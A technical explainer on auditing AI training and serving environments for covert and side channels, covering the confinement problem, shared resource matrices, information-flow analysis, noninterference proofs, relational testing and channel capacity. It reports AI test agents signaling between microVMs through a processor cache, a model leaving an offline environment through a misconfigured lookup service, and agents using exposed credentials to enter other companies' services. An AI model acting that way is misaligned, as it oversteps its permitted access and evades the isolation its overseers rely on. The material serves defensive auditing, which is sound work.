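# Auditing AI deployment environments for unintended information leakage channels

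## What is an unintended leakage channel?

An unintended leakage channel is a route by which information leaves a computer system, or crosses a boundary inside it, although nobody intended the route to carry information. The time a reply takes, the size of an encrypted packet, or an error message about a full disk can each be such a route. The subject dates from the early 1970s, when people who did not trust one another ran programs on the same machines. The US Department of Defense included it in its criteria for secure computers in 1983. The National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* of 1993 sets four objectives for the analysis: identify the channels, determine the highest bandwidth each can reach, handle them under a defined policy, and produce evidence that the policy covers them all. Companies that train and serve large AI models now need to do the same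 analysis on much bigger machines.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading files the customer had not given it. Stopping it from passing on the data it did receive was harder, and Lampson named this the confinement problem. He considered a leak worse than an ordinary malfunction because a customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence when claiming restitution, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign of it.

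Lampson's list of possible leaks starts with crude ones. The service could store the data until its owner next calls it, write them to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner's program a message. It could also encode them in the bill, which the owner has to see. If the system prevents one program from writing a file while another has it open, the service can signal just by opening and closing files that the owner can test. The last channel on the list is the load on the machine. The service varies how much it computes and how much it reads and writes, and a program running alongside observes the change in performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory supplies codes that can send a message reliably through it as long as the effect is not zero.

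A confined program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought this "total isolation" impractical, since even paging and time-slicing involve the supervisor (the core of the operating system) without an explicit request from the program. He proposed trusting the supervisor, confining every untrusted program that a confined one calls, and letting the customer set in advance everything the service puts into the remaining channels, including the bill and the system load. The supervisor would enforce those values, if necessary by slowing the program or generating pointless disk traffic. He conceded that this could use a lot of computing resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much information the channels carry.

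Steven Lipner argued in 1975, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". In *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, Proctor and Neumann (1992) complained that much of the later work had only slowed covert channels down, even though a clever adversary can generally compromise classified data through even the slowest one.

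### Two programs and a disk

Suppose that programs A and B run on one computer. Only A handles secrets, and the rules forbid it from communicating with B. Both programs write to the same disk, which has limited space.

In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls a meeting at the research corporation MITRE about an experimental secure kernel. He had just proved that the kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a standard set of formal rules about who may read and write what. The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained how a program at a high secrecy level could signal to one at a lower level by using up the disk quota. The proof was sound, but this kind of access control model doesn't account for a program's ability to observe free space.

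In a **storage channel**, one party changes a stored value or state and another observes it. For example, if A fills the disk, B's next write fails. In a **timing channel**, the information lies in when something happens or how long it takes. If the disk has plenty of room but A is writing heavily, B's writes take longer. In practice, according to Gligor (1993) in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (the full title of the *Guideline*), B must observe a delay as it happens, whereas a disk can stay full indefinitely and B can check it at any time while it is full. Gligor concedes that there is no fundamental distinction in theory, and that replacing a stored synchronisation signal with a clock reading turns a storage channel into a timing channel.

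Another distinction concerns A's part in the matter. In a **covert channel**, a sender deliberately signals to a receiver. In a **side channel**, the system leaks without any willing sender. NIST's *side channel* entry, in the glossary of the US standards institute, speaks of inferring a secret from characteristics such as execution time, memory or power consumption. The disk supports all four combinations:

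| | A signals on purpose (covert channel) | A leaks unwittingly (side channel) |
|---|---|---|
| **B observes a stored state (storage)** | A fills the disk or leaves room, and B's write fails or succeeds | A's job happens to fill the disk, and B can infer that the job is large |
| **B observes a duration (timing)** | A writes heavily or stays quiet, and B times its own writes | A's ordinary work slows the disk, and B can infer when A is busy |

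An auditor who finds the shared disk has therefore found both a possible covert channel and a possible side channel. It is usually better to measure the covert channel, because a deliberate sender can choose the best available code, so its rate is an upper limit on what an unwitting program leaks through the same resource. The **capacity** of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry bits with an arbitrarily small error rate. In this literature, **bandwidth** means the information rate in bits per second, which Gligor calls an abuse of the term because engineers measure bandwidth in hertz.

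The term "covert" has broadened since the early papers. Lampson used it only for routes such as the load on the machine and treated storage channels separately. In current usage, as Millen notes, it covers both storage and timing channels.

A covert channel needs a sender inside the system that leaks information deliberately. For decades this meant a Trojan horse, a useful-looking program with a hidden function, and many people doubted that the threat was real. Millen reports that whether any malicious party had actually tried it remained an open question for years, until the cryptographer Bob Morris was asked at a workshop and said yes. Side channels don't need such a sender, and Proctor and Neumann mention channels that a malicious user can exploit directly, typically where the secret is how busy the system is at some level.

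### What a channel needs

The disk leaks because there are four things: a shared resource, a party that affects it, a party that observes it, and synchronisation between the two parties. Gligor reduces the core of this to a triple of a variable inside the trusted part of the system, the operations that alter it, and the operations that reveal it. The variable is easy to miss because programmers do not think of it as data. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* gives the example of a server with a queue of requests. If the queue has a finite size and clients can add and remove entries, one client can control whether the queue is full and another can detect it, as with the free space on the disk.

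To synchronise, B must read each bit after A sends it, and A must wait for B to read it before sending the next. Otherwise, B will miss some bits and count others twice. In Lampson's example, A and B communicate by opening and closing three files, using one for data and two to signal readiness. A common clock can also keep them synchronised. With a side channel, A doesn't cooperate, so B has to watch continuously or find a way to trigger A's work at a known time.

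If nothing A does changes anything B can observe, the system has the property of **noninterference**, and there is no channel from A to B. A shared pool of free disk space is enough to break this property, because A can change how much space is left and B can observe the change.

Whether an effect counts as a leak also depends on the rules in force. The *Guideline* collects five competing definitions of a covert channel, including Kemmerer's, which is based on the use of "entities not normally viewed as data objects". It prefers the definition that a communication is covert if and only if the policy forbids it. Under a policy of strict separation, both B's effect on A's disk writes and A's effect on B's are violations. Under a military policy that lets information flow upwards, B may send A anything, so only A's effect on B matters. An audit therefore has to begin with a written statement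 of who may send what information to whom. Gligor adds that looking for covert channels is pointless where the rules cannot stop a program from releasing data by ordinary means. This applies to an AI agent with an unrestricted web browser, which can send data out directly instead of signalling through disk writes.

### Smuggling and break-ins

Suppose now that A may send B a daily report and hides a secret in its choice of words. This is misuse of an intended output, the modern form of Lampson's bill. Millen calls it information hiding, and the technique is usually called steganography. The parties have permission to communicate, but forbidden content travels inside the permitted content. Separate disks would close the disk channel, but the report has to go out, so one can only restrict its form and limit what fits inside it. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill would still carry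 a few bits or tens of bits.

Suppose instead that A exploits a bug in the disk software and writes straight into B's memory. This is a break-in because A exceeds its authorised access. Under NIST's definition, a *covert channel* transfers information in violation of the security policy without exceeding either party's access authorisations. Proctor and Neumann observe that covert channels are typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, and in the original disk example every component works as its designers specified. The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 was also a break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that agents in an evaluation found exposed credentials on the internet and used some of them to get into other companies' services. Revoking a credential or fixing a bug ends that sort of access, but does not stop two programs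 from communicating through a disk they legitimately share.

The line is less clear than the definitions suggest, and Gligor calls it an unresolved issue. He provisionally sorts channels by what it would take to remove them. Some are fundamental and will appear under any specification as long as programs share processors, buses or memory. Others come from a particular design choice, which the designers could reverse by losing some speed or compatibility. A channel with no such justification is a flaw, and the developers should remove it. On this reading, the full-disk signal comes from a design choice, since giving each program a fixed amount of space would end it, while the slow writes will persist as long as both programs use the same hardware.

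### The environment under audit

An AI company's systems contain many resources that behave like the disk. Models run on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors. Accelerator memory holds the **model weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. A large model is spread over many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over fast links.

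Serving software passes customers' requests to the accelerators. It runs requests from many **tenants** (the customers or workloads that share a machine or service) through the model together in a batch, because an accelerator that handles one request at a time wastes most of its capacity. One tenant's long request can therefore affect how long another's takes. Many of these systems also keep a **prefix cache**, a store of intermediate results that the software reuses when a new prompt begins the same way as an earlier one, which saves work and lets the reply start sooner.

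Other machines run the code that models write. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes the company's **sandboxes** as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. Some operators build sandboxes as **microVMs**, lightweight virtual machines that each have their own operating system kernel. A microVM separates software, but several microVMs usually share one physical host and its processor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had signaled between microVMs through the processor's cache (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, 2026).

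Few sandboxes are completely sealed. Software inside them writes logs, which people and monitoring programs read outside. It also looks up the numeric addresses that match names, commonly by querying a server elsewhere. In September 2026, a misconfigured lookup service gave a model in training a way out of OpenAI's offline environment, according to the company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Agents also need software packages, and before the July incident OpenAI let sandboxes without internet access get them from a third-party service. These are points of **egress**, places where traffic may leave. They are hard to remove entirely. OpenAI cut back its connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

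### Four places to observe from

What a channel can give away depends on where the observer is.

**On the network**, an observer can be an internet provider or anyone else with access to a link between the customer and the service. Encryption hides the traffic's content but not its timing, volume or destination. Prompts and replies are most at risk, since traffic analysis of encrypted chats can narrow down a conversation's topic.

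**Another tenant** needs only an account. They send their own requests and measure how the service responds. A reply that starts unusually soon may mean that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Where tenants run code on the same physical processor, cryptographic keys can also leak. According to NIST, side-channel attackers most commonly seek sensitive information such as these keys.

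An attacker's code inside a compromised server can read whatever the serving process reads, which may include prompts, keys and model weights. It can also use shared hardware to observe neighbouring processes whose memory it has no permission to read. But it may have no way to send this data out, especially if the operator has set network boundaries like those SecurityWeek describes OpenAI setting in 2026, which prevent one compromised workload from reaching the internet or the internal network by itself. This is very nearly the case of Lampson's service, with the model's owner in place of the customer. The size of the loss depends on how fast data can leave, because a key is a few hundred bits long and the weights of a large model are many billions of numbers.

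An isolated workload, such as an agent in a sandbox, observes only its own machine and the few services it may call. It could still pick up the answers to a test from a store or cache that it shares with the grading software or with an agent that has solved the same task. Leakage can also undermine the separation between agents. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI permits communication only between authorised agents. If a hundred agents can communicate with each other, an evaluator is wrong to score them as a hundred independent attempts.

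An adversary can hold more than one of these positions. Code inside a server may have the weights but no internet connection, while an accomplice without access to the server can observe outgoing traffic on the network. If the code can affect the size or timing of that traffic, it can use those changes to signal to the accomplice. An auditor who examined each position separately could miss this channel.

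## How does an auditor find the channels?

Even a small operating system has too many variables for an auditor to find its channels by intuition. The US criteria for secure computers did not prescribe a method, but Gligor rejects any undocumented search that evaluators cannot repeat on test cases they choose themselves.

Which channels an auditor finds depends heavily on what the auditor can read. Reference manuals are easy to obtain, but they describe a system from the outside and may be written too late for the design to change. A formal specification is available earlier, but it usually leaves out parts of the finished program. When analysts compared the specification and code of SCOMP, a secure system from Honeywell, they found a significant amount of code for tasks such as performance monitoring and debugging that had no counterpart in the specification. Such code counts as irrelevant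 to security policy, but its variables could carry signals. Source code is the best basis for finding storage channels in software, but reading it takes skilled people a long time, and it doesn't cover the hardware. An AI company can read its own serving software, but it may have only the manual for a machine it rents.

### The shared resource matrix

In *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer proposed a method that works on English requirements, formal specifications and code. The auditor draws a table with a row for each attribute of a shared resource and a column for each operation. An attribute is one aspect of a resource, such as whether a file is locked or how large it is. Kemmerer lists attributes instead of whole resources because one process may be able to see only the lock and another only the size.

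The auditor then reads the description of each operation and marks a cell R if the operation references the attribute and M if it modifies it. In an English description, words such as "if" and "checks" usually indicate an R, and words such as "set" and "replace" usually indicate an M. The University of Texas lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* gives R a narrower meaning, that the operation provides information about the attribute. Kemmerer's broader marking is safer because an operation can read one attribute without reporting it and then change another that somebody else can see.

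The next step, the transitive closure, deals with this case. Suppose a login operation checks the password file and then updates a list of active users, and a second operation reads the list. The second operation doesn't access the password file itself, but the list it reads depends on a check of that file, so the auditor adds an R for the password file to the second operation's column. In general, if operation *p* references attribute *a*, and operation *q* modifies *a* and references attribute *b*, then *p* indirectly references *b*. The auditor applies this rule until it produces no new entries.

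Only rows that contain both an R and an M can hold a channel. Kemmerer's minimum conditions for a storage channel, which the full disk illustrated, are a shared attribute, a sender that can change it, a receiver that can detect the change, and synchronisation. For a timing channel, both parties also need access to a clock, and the sender must be able to vary how long the receiver takes to detect a change in the attribute. The matrix helps with the conditions about access. To show that the two parties could coordinate, the auditor has to find a plausible scenario, which Kemmerer says takes imagination and insight into the system.

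The auditor sorts each reference to a shared attribute into one of four classes. The two processes may already have a legal way to communicate, in which case the channel doesn't matter. The receiver may learn nothing useful. The sender and receiver may be the same process. If none of these applies, the reference belongs to the fourth class, potential channels.

Kemmerer's own example is a toy system with eight file operations. Five attributes had both an R and an M, but after examining them he kept only two as potential channels: whether a file is locked, and which processes have it open for reading. The second works because no process can lock a file for writing while another is reading it. A process that has permission to write the file, but not to read it, can therefore find out whether a reader has it open by trying to lock it. The attribute recording who locked a file was harmless, because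 any process that could get information from it either already had that information or could communicate openly.

He then added one operation, which lets a process give up the processor early. Until then, no operation could modify the attribute that records which process is running, so he could ignore it. With the new operation, one process could affect how long another waited for its turn, which created a timing channel. An auditor therefore can't approve a new operation in an already approved system by looking at that operation alone, since it may put an M in a row that had only Rs.

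Millen recalls that people preferred the matrix to the automated tools of the time because they could use it with only a summary of commands, although he doesn't recommend this. A matrix made that way can miss operations. Gligor's guide compares a matrix for Xenix, a version of Unix, drawn from the reference manuals, with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix. For one of three variables, the matrix lacked about half of the operations that read or modified it, and for another it lacked a third. Kemmerer knew that a description can leave out details that create channels. His English description lets any number of processes open a file, but a real program would have a limit, and a process could signal by reaching it.

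His method also assumes a single processor, one active process at a time, and operations that cannot be interrupted. An AI server breaks all of these assumptions. An auditor can still draw the matrix, but "modifies" must then include effects that last only while an operation runs, such as traffic on a shared link.

### A matrix for a small AI environment

Suppose that one host runs two sandboxes, A and B, for different projects. A's project is confidential. B may send A anything, but nothing may pass from A to B. Each sandbox can fetch a software package, send a prompt to a model, write a file, run code, and look up a name. The system is invented, and it works like this:

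- A package server keeps packages in memory. If it doesn't have the one a sandbox asks for, it looks up the address of an outside supplier, downloads the package and saves a copy on the host's disk before delivering it.
- The resolver, which answers name lookups for the sandboxes and the package server, stores recent answers.
- The model service has a prefix cache, but it reuses an entry only for the project that created it.
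- The sandboxes write to the same disk, and their processor cores share a cache.

Every operation executes some instructions on the host. To keep the table small, executing those instructions counts as running code, and whenever a sandbox saves something, that counts as writing a file. Entries in brackets come from the transitive closure.

| | Fetch a package | Send a prompt | Write a file | Run code | Look up a name |
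|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Package cache** | R, M | | (R) | | (R) |
| **Prefix cache** | | R, M | | | |
| **Disk load** | R, M | | R, M | | (R) |
| **Processor cache** | | | | R, M | |
| **Resolver state** | R, M | | (R) | | R, M |

All five rows contain both letters, so every attribute is a candidate. Eleven cells contain an R, and the auditor has to consider each one as a way B might learn what A has been doing.

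| What B does | Attribute | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a package | Package cache | Real | A package that A has already fetched arrives sooner |
| Fetches a package | Disk load | Real | Saving a new package takes longer while A is writing |
| Fetches a package | Resolver state | Real | The download starts sooner if A's activity has left the supplier's address in the resolver |
| Sends a prompt | Prefix cache | Impossible to use, provided that A's entries never affect B's | B's prompts cannot match A's entries |
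| Writes a file | Disk load | Real | B's writes slow down when A is writing |
| Writes a file | Package cache (indirect) | Real | Extra disk traffic can mean that A asked for a missing package |
| Writes a file | Resolver state (indirect) | Harmless | The server saves the same package whether or not the address was stored |
| Runs code | Processor cache | Real | A's memory use changes how quickly B's data arrive |
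| Looks up a name | Resolver state | Real | A name that A has looked up gets a faster answer |
| Looks up a name | Package cache (indirect) | Real | A stored supplier address can mean that a package was missing |
| Looks up a name | Disk load (indirect) | Harmless | The server looks up the address before it uses the disk |

"Real" here means a channel has a plausible scenario, not that anybody has measured it. Some of the eight could be too slow or noisy to matter. Most of the eight also run from B to A, but those flows are legal because the policy allows that direction.

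An auditor would most easily miss the indirect entry for name lookups. If the operator notices the package cache and gives each project its own package server, B can no longer see which packages A has fetched. But if the two servers still use the same resolver, B can look up the supplier's name and perhaps tell that A's server has just fetched something from outside. A better remedy for that row would be to load all permitted packages in advance and forbid downloads. A could then no longer change the package cache, so none of the row's three cells could be used.

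The two harmless entries show the weakness of the closure rule, which assumes that whatever an operation reads can influence whatever it modifies. The package server reads the disk load, in the sense that it waits when the disk is busy, and it modifies the resolver's state. But it modifies that state before it waits, so the wait cannot affect the result.

Millen (1987) points out that error messages denying access to an object also convey information. If the package server refused some requests only while A was busy, for example, the auditor would need to add another row to the matrix. The matrix doesn't help with an attribute that nobody has written down. A list based on the sandbox's manual might well omit the processor cache, which OpenAI's test agents used to signal between microVMs.

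With five operations, an auditor can follow the chains by eye. For larger systems, *Covert flow trees* (Kemmerer and Porras, 1991) introduced a tree that an analyst uses to search systematically for sequences of operations that relay information through attributes until a listening process detects it. Each path through the tree gives one such sequence. In the example, one path would be "A fetches a missing package, B looks up the supplier", and another "A fetches a package, B fetches the same one". A path gives the auditor more information than an R in a cell, because it lists the events to reproduce in a test. Kemmerer and Porras designed the trees for storage channels, so an auditor has to look for delays separately.

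### Timing channels and the two clocks

Gligor says that the matrix applies in principle to timing channels but doesn't specifically help auditors find them. One difficulty is that Kemmerer's conditions for a timing channel are too strict. *Formal Methods and Automated Tool for Timing-Channel Identification in TCB Source Code* (He and Gligor, 1992) gives a counterexample in which the receiver never touches the resource that the sender manipulates. Several processes are waiting for the processor, with the receiver last. The sender uses up a resource that the processes ahead of the receiver need. They can't finish their work as usual, which changes how long the receiver waits.

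The same can happen in a model service. A's long request may delay a third customer's request, which delays B's. An auditor who looked only for resources that both A and B use would miss this route.

He and Gligor also drop the requirement that the sender have a clock, because only the receiver has to measure anything, and a wall clock is enough for that. Their revised conditions are that the sender can alter the system's state, that doing so affects the receiver's response time, that the receiver has a time reference, and that something synchronises the sender and receiver. They assume that any modern system has a time reference.

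In *An analysis of covert timing channels*, Wray (1991) questioned the division of channels into storage and timing channels. He treated a timing channel as a comparison of two clocks, where a clock can be any series of events that the receiver observes. One clock serves as the reference, and the sender speeds up or slows down the other. In the example above, B could compare the arrival of a package with the system clock, a loop that counts upwards, or the completion of its own disk writes.

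This helps with channels that fit neither category well. Millen mentions one that uses the position of a disk's arm, which people have described both as a timing channel with a storage exploitation and as a storage channel with a timing exploitation. The sender's last request leaves the arm in a certain place. The receiver then asks for data from two places on the disk, and which data arrives first depends on where the arm was. The receiver compares two series of events without ever reading the time.

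Taking the system clock away from a sandbox therefore doesn't remove its timing channels. B can observe when each of its five kinds of operation finishes, which already gives ten pairs of clocks to compare. An auditor who follows Wray lists these series of events alongside the shared resources and asks, for each pair of series, whether A can affect one without affecting the other in the same way. Wray argued that his method and the matrix together could construct all the channels in a system, but this holds only if the lists of events and resources are both complete.

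### Reading the flows in source code

Information-flow analysis starts from individual program statements. The statement `a := b` moves information from *b* to *a*. A statement such as `if v = k then w := b else w := c` also creates an implicit flow from *v* to *w*, because anyone who sees which value *w* received may be able to infer something about *v*. The analyst gives each variable a security level and requires that information never flow to a variable whose level doesn't permit it. Each flow then becomes a formula that a theorem prover tries to prove, and a failed proof indicates a possible channel.

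The analysis is easy to automate and, according to Gligor, doesn't miss any flow that leads to a covert channel in the specification or code being examined. However, it produces many false alarms, informally called formal flows. In the SCOMP analysis, 68 formulas could not be proved, and 14 of them corresponded to covert channels. Another tool reported 117 illegal flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

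Most of the trouble comes from the security levels. The variables that matter, such as the number of free entries in a table, belong to the operating system and have no fixed level, because their level depends on who is using them at the time. In Gligor's example, a system call that creates or opens a message queue passes information through a shared variable. The call checks the caller's permissions before it alters or reveals the variable, and these checks prevent every illegal flow, but a tool that examines only the form of the statements still reports a violation.

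A method that Tsai, Gligor and Chandersekaran published in 1990 deals with this by leaving security levels until later. The analyst first determines which variables in the operating system's core (the kernel) a program can alter or view, directly or through other variables and alternative names. The analyst applies the security rules only once it's clear which objects the flows connect. The method also locates where in the code an access check or a delay belongs. Applying it by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. Gligor and He later built a tool that automated much of this work.

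Some illegal flows can't be used to leak information. In Unix, for example, the operations for reading and writing a file call the same internal function with different settings. An analysis of that function finds all its flows, including some that only a write can trigger, and these can't form a channel for a read. Starting a new process changes the system's table of open files, but only by increasing the count of processes that use an entry. It doesn't take up a new entry, so a process can't use this to signal by filling the table. Someone has to sort out such cases by hand, which Gligor considers manageable because there are usually several orders of magnitude fewer potential channels than flows.

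For timing channels, He and Gligor look for branches and loops. If the receiver's program takes different paths depending on a variable the sender can change, its running time may reveal the variable's value. A model service's check for a stored prefix is such a branch. By controlling how long its own program runs, a sender can also affect when the receiver's program starts.

No tool can decide in general whether two branches take equally long, because this is equivalent to the halting problem. He and Gligor therefore assume that two branches always differ and accept more false alarms. Their method leaves out hardware channels, which depend on how each machine is configured and don't appear in the source code. This omission is serious for an AI company, because the same serving software may run on several kinds of accelerator.

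Millen gives a less technical reason why flow analysis did not spread. The early tools worked on formal specifications, and "no real programmer liked to write formal specifications", so people used the tools only a few times.

### Proving that there is no channel

The methods described so far produce lists of suspects. Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982, states what it would mean for there to be none. Gligor presents it as follows. Treat the trusted part of the system as a machine that receives inputs from users and returns an output for each. Let *w* be any sequence of inputs that ends with one from Y, and let *Y(w)* be the output that Y receives for that last input, if the machine began in its initial state. Let *w/X* be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. Then X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such *w*,

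*Y(w) = Y(w/X)*.

In other words, Y gets the same answer as if X had never done anything. The definition covers X's whole history because an effect may be delayed. If the machine stored X's inputs and revealed them to Y an hour later, no input would affect Y's next output, but there would still be a channel.

Nobody can check every possible sequence of inputs, so Goguen and Meseguer proved an "unwinding theorem" that lets an analyst check single steps instead. Two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y gets the same output from both and if the same input, whoever sends it, leads from them to states that are also equivalent for Y. X is noninterfering with Y if and only if every input from X takes the machine from any state to one that is equivalent, for Y, to the state before the input.

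The analyst decides which variables Y is allowed to see and treats the rest as hidden. The analyst then proves three things: Y's outputs depend only on visible variables, X's inputs never change a visible variable, and hidden variables never affect visible ones.

This test raises a problem with the example's prefix cache that the matrix didn't. A's entries belong in B's blind spot because B's prompts can never match them. But if both projects' entries compete for the same memory, A's prompts can push out B's entries. When B then repeats an earlier prompt, it finds that the reply starts late. A hidden variable has affected a visible one, so the proof fails. The class "impossible to use" therefore needs the condition attached to it, and the operator can meet that condition only by giving each project a fixed share of the memory or something equivalent.

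The method can fail if the analyst chooses the wrong model. Gligor counts data values, error messages and acknowledgements among the outputs. If the analyst doesn't also include the time of a reply, a proof of noninterference doesn't rule out timing channels, and the analyst would miss the late reply described above. Millen adds that the analyst has to find a suitable definition of what Y can view, and will get false alarms again without the best one.

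Gligor calls noninterference analysis "optimistic" because it tries to prove that interference is absent. It therefore suits components that are supposed to be isolated, and is less useful for an operating system kernel with many shared variables. Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both noninterference and the shared resource matrix to a design for the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, a high-security computer, and found covert channels. In an AI environment, an auditor could sensibly attempt a proof for small components meant to keep things separate, such as the code that assigns cache entries to projects, and use the matrix for everything around them.

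### Running the system twice

The definition of noninterference compares two runs, one with X's inputs and one without. This suggests an experiment, usually called relational testing. The tester runs the system twice, changing only A's secret and keeping everything B does the same, and compares what B can observe. A single run is not enough, because a reply that takes 80 milliseconds is evidence of a leak only if it would have taken 60 with a different secret.

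The tester's measurements depend on where the observer is, and can range from packet sizes to traces left in a processor's cache. To test the indirect lookup channel in the example, the tester could have A fetch a missing package in one run and a stored package in the other, then time the same lookup by B after each run.

Real machines behave slightly differently on each run even when the secret stays the same, so the tester runs both versions many times, in random order, and compares the distributions of the results. It also helps to compare two batches of runs with the same secret. If those differ too, the test is picking up something other than the secret, such as a processor that slows down as it gets hot.

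Testing a processor this way takes an additional step. A program generates many short sequences of instructions and runs each with different secret values, but some differences between the runs are expected. If the instructions use a secret to choose a memory address, for example, any processor with a cache will leave different traces. So the tester first writes down which information the processor may reveal, in a specification sometimes called a leakage contract, and compares only secrets that should leave the same traces under that contract. If their traces repeatedly differ, the processor leaks something the contract doesn't allow. The tester doesn't need the chip's design, so the approach is useful for hardware that the source-code methods can't reach.

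A tester can check for side channels by changing the secret in an ordinary program. To look for covert channels, the tester also has to vary A's behaviour, as a deliberate sender would. The simplest test comes directly from the definition and compares runs where A is active with runs where A does nothing. This can reveal influence through a resource that nobody put in the matrix.

A repeatable difference is strong evidence of a flow, and a tester can show it to a sceptical engineer. Finding no difference is much weaker evidence that there is no flow, because it covers only the cases tried. The five operations in the example allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences of ten operations, not counting the choice of which package to fetch or which name to look up. The matrix can help the tester decide which sequences to try first.

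The experiment also doesn't show which resource is responsible. If B's lookups are faster after A has fetched a missing package, the resolver is the most likely cause, but a busy network could produce the same difference. The tester can give B a separate resolver and repeat the runs. If the difference disappears, the resolver was responsible.

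## How is the bandwidth of a channel estimated?

A repeatable difference between two runs shows that information flows, but not how fast. If name lookups in sandbox B speed up after sandbox A has fetched a package, the channel might carry one bit a minute or several hundred a second, and an operator would respond to those cases differently. Auditors can calculate the rate from a model of the channel and the time each operation takes. They can also run a sender and a receiver and measure how much information gets through in a given time.

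### Errors and capacity

In the shared disk example, A could either write heavily or stay quiet in each millisecond while B times its own writes. A then sends 1,000 symbols a second, each with two possible values. If B read all of them correctly, the channel would carry 1,000 bits a second. If B misreads 10% of them, the rate falls below 900 bits a second, because B doesn't know which symbols are wrong and A has to add redundancy that lets B correct them.

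The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the cost of this in 1948. Let X be the symbol A sends and Y what B observes. The entropy of X is B's uncertainty about the symbol beforehand, in bits:

*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*.

Here *p(x)* is the probability that A sends symbol *x*, and the sum runs over all the symbols. *H(X|Y)* is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after B has seen Y. The **mutual information** is the difference between the two:

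*I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)*.

It depends on how often A uses each symbol. Shannon capacity is the highest mutual information A can reach by choosing those frequencies:

*C = max I(X;Y)*, over all choices of *p(x)*.

In the disk example, errors affect both symbols equally, so A sends the most information by using them equally often, which makes *H(X)* 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of an event with probability 0.1, H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.469 bits. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per symbol, or about 531 bits a second. It would be 189 bits a second with 25% errors, 29 with 40%, and zero with 50%, because B's readings would then be no better than random guesses.

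A channel's capacity depends on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. *Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) describes a chess program that responds in 1 millisecond to a lone user and in 2 milliseconds if anybody else is playing. Errors occur in only one direction, because other players can slow a fast response but nothing can speed up a slow one. If 10% of the fast responses arrive late and the receiver never misreads a slow one, the capacity is about 0.76 bits per symbol.

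Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* connects Shannon's information theory to the state machines that Goguen and Meseguer used to define noninterference. If noninterference holds, the receiver's observations do not reduce its uncertainty about the sender's input, so the channel's capacity is zero.

### Symbols that take different times

A timing channel encodes information in delays, so one symbol usually takes longer to send than another. The sender can convey more information in the same time by using the faster symbol more often, so the estimate should maximise bits per second rather than bits per symbol.

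Suppose that a fast reply takes one tick of the clock, a slow one takes two, and B never confuses them. Let *N(n)* be the number of different messages that last exactly *n* ticks. Each message starts either with a fast symbol, which leaves *n* − 1 ticks for the rest, or with a slow one, which leaves *n* − 2. So

*N(n) = N(n−1) + N(n−2)*.

There are 89 possible messages of ten ticks, so choosing one conveys log₂ 89, or about 6.5 bits, which is 0.65 bits a tick. As messages get longer, *N(n)* grows in proportion to *Xⁿ* for some growth factor *X*. Substituting *Xⁿ* for *N(n)* in the equation and dividing by *Xⁿ* gives *X*⁻¹ + *X*⁻² = 1, whose positive root is (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. The capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits a tick. If a tick lasts 10 milliseconds, the capacity is about 69 bits a second.

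For symbols with durations *t₁*, *t₂* and so on, the capacity is log₂ *X*, where *X* is the largest root of

*Σ X^(−tⱼ) = 1*.

Shannon stated this result for telegraphs and similar systems, and Millen applied it to covert channels in 1989. Moskowitz and Miller fixed a gap in Shannon's proof. Shannon had defined capacity as the limit of log₂ *N(n)* divided by *n*, but this limit doesn't always exist. For example, if the symbols take two and four ticks, no message lasts an odd number of ticks. Moskowitz and Miller used the limit superior instead, which in effect ignores the lengths at which there are no messages. They also confirmed that A reaches capacity by using each symbol with probability *X^(−tⱼ)*. If the symbols take one and two ticks, A would send the faster one about 62% of the time. Using both equally often would give 0.667 bits a tick, 4% less than capacity.

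Many channels also have a memory. If the disk is already full, A can signal "full" again without doing anything. Millen represents such a channel as a graph whose states record the last symbol sent, and two states are usually enough. *Channel capacity of a telegraph* (Cook, 2024) gives Shannon's general formula. It uses a square table with *X^(−bᵢⱼ)* in row *i* and column *j*, where *bᵢⱼ* is the duration of a symbol that takes the channel from state *i* to state *j*. The terms are added together if several symbols make the same move, and 1 is then subtracted from each entry on the diagonal. The capacity is log₂ *X* for the largest real *X* that makes the determinant of the table zero.

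Gligor works through an example from Secure Xenix, in which two programs signal by filling a table of file records. The times include the sender's action, the receiver's check and the switches between the two programs:

| State of the table | Time to send 0 | Time to send 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 18.4 ms (leaves it not full) | 18 ms (stays full) |
| Not full | 18.2 ms (stays not full) | 30 ms (leaves it full) |

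The determinant condition becomes

*(1 − X^(−18)) (1 − X^(−18.2)) = X^(−48.4)*,

where 48.4 is the time for a round trip between the states, 18.4 + 30. The root is about 1.0336, so the capacity is 0.0476 bits per millisecond, or 47.6 bits a second.

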